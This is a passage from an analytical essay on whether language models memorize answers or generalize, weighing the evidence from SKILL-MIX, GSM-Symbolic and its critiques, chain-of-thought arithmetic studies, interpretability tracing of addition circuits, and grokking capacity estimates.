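Another approach compares the number of combinations with the size of the training text instead of the weights. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. They picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, illustrating all k skills. In one reply on duelling, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who considers victory as certain as an object's fall and blames any defeat on uneven ground.

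Language models can have enough storage capacity to memorize such texts. After Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills, there were still about 3 billion ways to combine five skills with a topic, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of those they sampled. If that rate held for all the combinations, storing one text for each success, at about 80 tokens per text and 2 bits per token, would take roughly 60 billion bits, which a model with 17 billion parameters could hold. But a model can only memorize texts that are in its training data, and Yu and colleagues argue that many of these were not.

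Suppose that a share s of short texts illustrate an average skill, that a share t are about an average topic, and that skills and topics occur independently of one another. In a collection of L sentences, the average number of texts that combine a particular set of k skills with a particular topic is then

sᵏ × t × L

If this number is below 1, it is also the largest share of combinations that the collection can contain. A model that succeeds on a larger share must have produced some combinations that are not in the collection. Yu and colleagues set a stricter threshold of one and a half times this number, above which more than a third of a model's successes must be new.

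They estimated the values from RedPajama, a public text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. With the common skills removed, s is at most 0.0144, t is at most 0.0022 and L is at most 50 billion. GPT-4's scores, which also exclude texts that simply name a skill, compare as follows:

| Skills | Share of combinations the collection can contain | GPT-4's share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No limit (about 5 texts per combination) | 48% |
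| 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% |

On these figures, at least two-fifths of GPT-4's successes with five skills used new combinations, as did almost all of its successes with six. None of the other nine models passed the threshold.

The result for five skills is weaker than it looks because the sample is small. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations for each value of k, then excluded those with a common skill. That should leave about 39 combinations of five skills, with about five successes, and about 32 combinations of six skills, with two or three successes. Five successes out of 39 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 4%, which is below the 7% that the collection could contain. Two or three out of 32 is still enough to put the rate for six skills above 0.1%.

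The result for six skills depends more on the estimate of s, because the formula raises it to the sixth power. If the average skill occurred in 3% of texts instead of 1.44%, the collection could contain about 8% of the combinations, and the evidence for new combinations would disappear. GPT-4 supplied the estimate by judging whether sampled texts showed a given skill, and if it missed half of the cases, the true rate would be about 3%.

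The assumption that skills occur independently is another weak point. Yu and colleagues checked it for pairs of skills, but checking larger groups was impractical. Texts about debating or advertising probably contain several rhetorical tricks at once. If the presence of earlier skills made each further skill 2.4 times as likely, six-skill combinations would be about 80 times as common as the formula predicts, which is again enough to account for GPT-4's score. The formula would partly offset this error because it counts every text separately, even when many show the same combination.

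The size of the collection matters less. OpenAI has not said what it trained GPT-4 on. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 3 8B, the limit for five skills would rise to about 85%, far above GPT-4's score, but the limit for six skills would be only about 1.2%.

GPT-4 also graded the texts, including its own, and Yu and colleagues noticed that models tend to give higher marks to models from the same family. Before the common skills were removed, Llama 2 gave full marks to 27% of GPT-4's six-skill texts, and GPT-4 gave full marks to 29%. Five researchers who graded a few texts disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average. But each combination counted as a success if any of three attempts earned full marks, so a lenient grader had three chances to give full marks wrongly.

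None of these problems is clearly large enough on its own to overturn the result for six skills, but two or three together could be. I would therefore treat the result as suggestive.

Even a secure result would not rule out that models combine smaller templates. Yu and colleagues take a "stochastic parrot" to be a model that can only reproduce combinations it has seen, but Bender and her co-authors had a looser kind of stitching in mind. A model could store one pattern for red herrings and another for metaphors, then fit both into a text about duelling that nobody had written before. Further training on example texts also raised scores somewhat in preliminary tests, which is why Yu and colleagues keep 90% of their skills and topics secret.

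### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known evidence that models do depend on templates comes from altering school problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with slots, and filled the slots in 50 different ways to make 5,000 new questions. They also made versions with extra clauses that add to the calculation, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. These are the scores of five of their 25 models:

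| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight worked versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, made little difference for some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. *Revisiting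 GSM-Symbolic* notes that their paper is still commonly cited.

The evidence that scores drop when names and numbers are changed has not held up well. Desi Ivanova and colleagues object in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the 100 original questions are only a sample. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the objection's assumptions but concede that, under those assumptions, their own results are not statistically significant.

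Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others. Performance changed significantly in only eight models. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight, which may have understood the problems but made mistakes in the harder arithmetic.

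The remaining cases had different causes. Gemma 2B, a small model, did equally well on old and new questions when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Phi-2 recovered when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns. But a drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the study did not test irrelevant clauses.

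Stronger models lose little when only names and numbers change. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested models from 2025 on these questions and on GSM-Plus, a collection that mixes rewording, distracting details and changed calculations. They also had language models rewrite the stories while keeping the calculation, so that a spreading infection might become a spreading rumour. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points compared with GSM8K, include:

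| Model | New names and numbers | GSM-Plus | New story | New story, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −4.2 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| o3 | −2.2 | −5.1 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 | −3.8 | −2.6 | −7.6 |

The last two columns exaggerate the effect of a new story. Singh and colleagues first gave the rewritten problems to three other models, then kept every problem that at least one of them got wrong and discarded many that all three got right. A set selected this way would be harder than GSM8K even if the new stories made no difference. Human reviewers checked the problems, so plain errors should be rare. The problems in the GSM-Plus column were not filtered by model performance, and the drops there, 4 to 5 points, are much smaller than the 19 points that o1-preview lost to irrelevant clauses in 2024. The two results are not directly comparable,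 though, because distracting details are only one of several changes in GSM-Plus.

### What a lower score shows

Changing the numbers in a question usually changes the correct answer, so a stored answer to the original doesn't help. Gemma 2 9B's score of 79.1% on new versions is therefore the better measure of what it can do without stored answers. At most, the 7.9-point drop shows how much its original score depended on having seen the questions, on their smaller numbers, or on luck. A model that has memorized some of the original questions may also have a good general method for solving them.

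Such a drop also doesn't support the template account in particular. A template with open slots accepts any name and any number, so a model that used one should do equally well on all 50 versions of a question, apart from arithmetic errors. Sensitivity to the particular numbers points to something more specific than a template, such as a remembered test question. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data.

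Irrelevant clauses are better evidence for templates, mainly because of the kind of mistake they cause. A merely confused model could have given any number for Oliver's kiwis, but two models gave exactly the number that comes from subtracting five, as the phrase "but five of them" would require in many school problems. This mistake fits a small template that links a phrase to an operation, but it also fits a model that understands the sentence and assumes, as pupils often learn to, that every detail in a school problem is there for a reason. Studdiford and Lupyan found, using nearby and distant landmarks, that people's reasoning depends on irrelevant content too.

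The weakness does not seem to be built into transformers. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on generated problems full of quantities that the answer doesn't need, and the model almost never used one. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the school problems in ordinary training data, by contrast, contain only necessary information. A failure on irrelevant clauses may therefore reveal more about what a model was trained on than about whether it retrieves or calculates.

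High scores call for the same caution, because the 5,000 altered questions have been public since 2024 and a later model would have more than enough capacity to memorize the answers, as with GPQA Diamond. Using software to generate new problems for every test, as Ye and colleagues and Singh and colleagues did, removes that possibility.

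## Whether models combine stored fragments

A model that solves new problems can't be retrieving stored answers to whole questions, but it could be combining smaller stored pieces. The addition method in Levesque's Book B uses only a hundred one-digit sums and four short procedures, which take so little storage that no realistic capacity limit can rule out a model that works the same way. Evidence about whether models do this has to come from which problems they get wrong and what happens inside them.

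### One small recall at a time

A model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers for each token of the answer. Bolton and colleagues limited their models to ten tokens after the equals sign, which left little room for working, and Qwen3.5-2B got only about a quarter of the three-digit products right. A model that writes out its working can recall a small fact, write it down and use it in the next recall, because everything it writes becomes part of its input.

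Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, show how this works for 7 × 26:

- 7 × 2 = 14
- 10 × 14 = 140
- 7 × 6 = 42
- 140 + 42 = 182

A model that knows one-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit number even if its training data contained no such product. Zhang and colleagues point out that this also saves storage, and say that without intermediate steps, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of digits. That figure is far too low for a lookup table, which grows exponentially with the number of digits, while the stock of small facts hardly grows.

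Written steps also introduce a new source of error, because a mistake in one step can carry into later ones. If the model recalls 7 × 2 as 15, it then adds 150 and 42 and answers 192, even though every later step is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly errors in earlier steps affect each later one.

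Their theory separates the part that answers each small question from the part that chooses the next question, and it takes the second part as given. A language model has to do both with the same weights. It might get every one-digit product right and still fail because it selects the wrong ones or combines too many at once.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a failure of this last kind. To multiply 983 by 43, a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters split the numbers into hundreds, tens and ones. It recalled products such as 9 × 4 = 36 correctly and added the right number of zeros, but answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. Models trained this way scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. They could add two numbers almost perfectly, but the training format required them to add as many as nine in a single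 step.

Smaller steps avoid this problem. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides multiplication into four subtasks: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, extracting a digit and attaching it to the left of the result. None is harder than adding one digit to a two-digit number. For 5,847 × 2, the model starts with 7 × 2 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. It then computes 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, 8 × 2 = 16 and 5 × 2 + 1 = 11, for a result of 11,694.

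Transformers can multiply long numbers reliably when they write out suitable intermediate steps. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), accuracy was between 99.82% and 99.96% at every length from 8 to 16 digits. The training set for 16-digit numbers had 5 million examples, out of about 10³² possible pairs.

A model may also have learned a procedure that it rarely uses. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication examples, some with working and some with only the answer. When only a tenth or a quarter of the examples included working, the models' accuracy stayed near zero because their most likely reply was a guess without working. The paper puts the chance of correctly guessing the product of two four-digit numbers at 1 in 100 million. The models' longer replies, which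 included working, were already correct, but a test before further training would have suggested that they could not multiply. That training, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy to 100%, mainly by making the models write out their working.

A person who uses the school method to multiply recalls small products in the right order, and is still multiplying. The same should be true of a model if a general rule determines what it recalls next. But a model could also get the order from memory, by copying stretches of worked examples that resemble the current problem. It would then fail wherever no stored stretch fits.

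### Matching parts of worked examples

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that transformers do rely on such copying. They used three tasks:

- multiplying two numbers of up to five digits
- solving Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine facts such as the owner and the pet of each house in a row
- choosing the numbers with the highest total from a list, without choosing two neighbours (from 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4)

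In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% and 59% of the time. Their accuracy on multiplication, list problems and puzzles fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on worked solutions, and when they trained it on multiplication for 420,000 steps, long after its scores had stopped improving.

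The training answers for multiplication take up at most 20 bits each, or 36 million bits in total, which about 10 million parameters could store. We therefore can't infer from capacity how GPT-3 reached its good scores. Dziri and colleagues instead drew the calculation behind each answer as a graph, linking each intermediate result to the results it depends on. They then counted how often parts of the graph had occurred in training with the same numbers. For problems the model got right, those parts had occurred much more often than for problems it got wrong.

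They also checked the models' working line by line. Early steps were nearly always correct, and later steps more often reused a wrong number from an earlier step than introduced a new mistake. On products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came after working that contained at least one mistake, so those answers cannot have come from the written steps alone.

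Some partly correct answers came from shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn these relations, and found that they had.

The link between familiar parts and correct answers is weaker evidence, because it is only a correlation. Numbers with many zeros are easier to multiply and also produce the same few intermediate results repeatedly. A model with a general but unreliable procedure could therefore show the same correlation. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not look inside the models to see which earlier text a step relied on.

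They also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If a calculation has n steps, each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and the model never repairs a mistake, the chance of a correct result is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The formula is correct, but it doesn't determine how small the error rate per step, ε, can become. In Mohsenvand's tests from October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly added 19 of 20 pairs of 1,000-digit numbers. If each column counts as one step, that is about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

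The same tests suggest that assuming a constant error rate is too simple. DeepSeek V4-Pro got 18 of 20 sums right at 300 digits. From that result, the formula predicts about 14 right at 1,000 digits, but the model got only 2. Something else must go wrong on the longest sums, such as the model losing its place. The formula also leaves out models' ability to check and correct their work.

Later models have moved well beyond the original multiplication problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave the same task to an early reasoning model, and already classed products of two six-digit numbers as small and went beyond 12 digits. Ye and colleagues' small transformers solved word problems with more operations than any in their training data, which is also evidence against Dziri and colleagues' broader claim that training on such data does not produce systematic problem-solving.

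A model's accuracy on Einstein's puzzle can depend heavily on how it keeps its working. *PENCIL* (2025) trained models on 10,000 puzzles of each size. With 25 million parameters and a rule for erasing finished steps, a model solved 97% of new five-house puzzles. When all the working stayed in the text, accuracy on puzzles larger than three houses fell to 25%, about the same as guessing. More reasoning does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on similar puzzles dropped sharply in its longer replies, while the drops for OpenAI's o3 were within the margin of error. The paper attributes the decline to excessive self-doubt, which is a different problem from lacking the right fragments.

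### Predicting where matching fails

*Faith and Fate* identified pattern matching only after the models had answered. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define it precisely enough to predict which new problems a model can solve with it.

Suppose a city and a month determine the weather, and the weather and an activity determine what people wear. A learner sees the city, month, activity and clothes, but never the weather. It sees that people wear boots for walking in Oslo in January and in Moscow in March, so it might conclude that "Oslo, January" and "Moscow, March" are interchangeable. If it has also seen that people wear gloves for cycling in Oslo in January, it can then answer "gloves" for cycling in Moscow in March, a case it has never seen.

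Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they have occurred in at least k shared contexts and given the same result each time. In the example, walking is one shared context, so k is 1. The coverage of a training set is every input reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. They define pattern matching as generalization within that coverage. A learner that can only match patterns has no basis for an answer outside it.

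They trained GPT-2 models on tasks with this structure, using 50 tokens and random rules so the models had no other regularity to exploit. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, 1 in 50, however long training continued. The models learned covered inputs faster when more shared contexts supported a swap. With k = 1, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input, but the models needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of them right.

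Chang and colleagues prove that with n tokens, the number of examples needed for complete success grows roughly as n to the power of

2.5 − 0.5/k

The models' measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the examples needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

The exponent was the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. With 50 tokens, the full table has 125,000 entries and takes about 700,000 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter even the 68-million-parameter model could store it more than 300 times. The models that failed had more than enough capacity to store the missing answers, but they had too little evidence to determine them.

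Matching works less well when one part of the input affects the answer in two ways. For example, if the dress code changes every month, the month affects the choice of clothes through both the weather and the dress code. Oslo in January and Moscow in March may have the same weather, but they are no longer interchangeable because their dress codes differ. The learner can swap only cities within the same month, so it has far fewer examples to learn from. Models trained on such a task did not fully succeed even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. One reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently for each value of the shared token (the equivalent of the month).

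Writing down the intermediate results only partly helped. For three-step tasks, it lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, but models still fell short when one input acted in two ways. Chang and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models struggle with planning, though they did not test this explanation.

They also name two ways to generalize that their definition excludes. A model can use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or it can reuse the same operation in different positions. Column addition depends on reuse, because what a model learns about 7 + 6 in the ones column also applies in the hundreds column. The experiments prevented such reuse by using unrelated random rules for each step. A model that adds 1,000-digit numbers must therefore be doing more than swapping equivalent fragments, unless its training text contained very many sums of that length.

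### Many narrow rules

Researchers can't determine what a model stores from its behaviour alone, so they also examine its internal activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers small enough for each model to process as single tokens, which meant numbers up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B.

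To find the components responsible for the answer, the researchers ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. With all other components fixed at their average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance.

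Within those feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the arithmetic. Each neuron becomes active for certain inputs and then makes certain output tokens more likely. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to types like these.

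None of these rules gives the answer by itself, but together they can. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 narrows these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results from 140 to 165 then leaves only 158. Each active neuron in the model adds a little support to several numbers, and the model outputs the number with the most support instead of eliminating candidates one by one.

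The researchers switched neurons off to test whether the rules cause the answers. Accuracy started at 95%, and removing all neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted that type's rule, and by less on other problems. Several other rules still supported each answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it far less.

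The model therefore stores links between patterns and groups of possible answers. It computes which patterns the two numbers fit and how much support each answer receives. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization of whole sums. This account also explains some mistakes. On the problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong, more heuristics applied on average than on those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less support.

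The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the rule by more than 60%. They note that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

Other researchers see more order in the same kind of calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes several such rotations happening at once in *a geometric calculator*. To add 6 and 8, the model computes a remainder of 4 on a circle of five and on a circle of ten, and combines these with results from other circles. Goodfire tested this by changing the model's position on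 the circles.

These accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. Someone who examined a rotation one neuron at a time would find neurons that respond to even numbers or to results ending in 8, which look like separate rules. Whether they count together as one algorithm or many heuristics depends on how well they fit together, but under either account the model does not look up the answer to 226 − 68 as a single entry.

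### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers that uses 30 million features, many of which represent one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They mapped how the features influence one another and tested the map by changing activity in the original model.

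Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a stored entry that says a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by a few units and the answer will still be right, because the last digit corrects it.

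Like many people, Claude has thus memorized the table of one-digit sums, but it doesn't carry a 1 as they do. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Textbooks explain addition this way, but the tracing showed that Claude had used a different method. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it follows an algorithm.

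The stored pairs have a mathematical explanation. A feature that adds up one contribution from each number and becomes active above a threshold cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the contributions for the first two sums have the same total as those for the other two. The model therefore needs an intermediate layer of features for narrower cases, such as particular pairs of digits.

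The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

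This is strong evidence for a reusable fragment. If Claude had simply remembered the date of that volume, changing part of its addition table should not have turned a 5 into an 8. The model can also use a stored sum as an intermediate step. When asked for (4 + 5) × 3, it had features that pushed towards 9 and others that represented the multiplication still to come, and it answered 27.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are among the successes. The addition map covers numbers below 100, so it doesn't explain thirty-digit sums, where knowing the rough size and the last digit would leave the middle digits undetermined. A model could apply the same fragments to a few digits at a time, but it would also need a way to track its position and pass on carries.

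### Room for the table, but a rule instead

Claude's two paths are surprising if one expects models to store whatever they have room for. All 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would take less than 80,000 bits, and a table of the additions that Nikankin and colleagues used would also fit easily in Llama 3 8B. Neither study found a model using such a table, possibly because of the way models learn.

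*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* studied this choice in small two-layer transformers. The models learned division in a number system that wraps around at a prime number. With the prime 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. For each prime, the researchers listed every possible division, trained the models on a random half and tested them on the other half.

For the prime 113, the training half has 6,328 divisions and about 43,000 bits of answers. At the study's measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, a model should need about 55,000 parameters to store them. Models with capacity to spare learned the rule without memorizing the answers first, with no delay between fitting the training half and solving the test half, although only models too small to store the answers might be expected to do so.

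The study explains this as a race. To measure how fast a model can memorize, the researchers timed it on random labels with the same number of bits. The time depended on the fraction f of the model's capacity that the data would fill, at about

12 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data. If the data would fill half of the capacity, memorizing takes about 3,100 passes. Doubling the model's size halves f and cuts this to about 190. Learning the rule also gets faster in larger models, but doubling the size only cuts that time roughly in half. A small model with enough room for the answers can therefore find the rule before it has finished memorizing. A larger one memorizes first and finds the rule later, which is grokking.

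Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times crossed almost perfectly predicted the order in which grokking set in, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The researchers' formulas also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168. They still found five cases above that limit, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

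Some models in the study learned the rule even though their measured capacity was slightly too small to store the training answers. For the prime 113, they solved nearly all the divisions, both in the half used for training and in the half held out. A table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits, roughly twice the models' measured capacity. This supports the capacity argument on a small scale, but not securely, because 55,000 parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 880,000 bits, so the table could in principle fit. The better reason to think these models learned a rule is that they solved divisions they had never seen.

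A large language model's capacity to store an addition table is weak evidence that it has memorized one. A trillion parameters could hold every sum of two five-digit numbers, but most of those sums probably appear rarely or never in the training text, and models need many repetitions to store an isolated fact. However, every sum in the text gives the model practice in the same rules. This suggests that a large model should learn some general method of addition long before it could memorize the table.

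Applying this account to commercial models is still a large step. The transformers in the study trained repeatedly on the same few thousand division problems, while large models train on most of their text only a few times. The researchers also needed new measurements to predict where grokking begins whenever they changed the training settings or the task, and their tests of deeper models were inconclusive.
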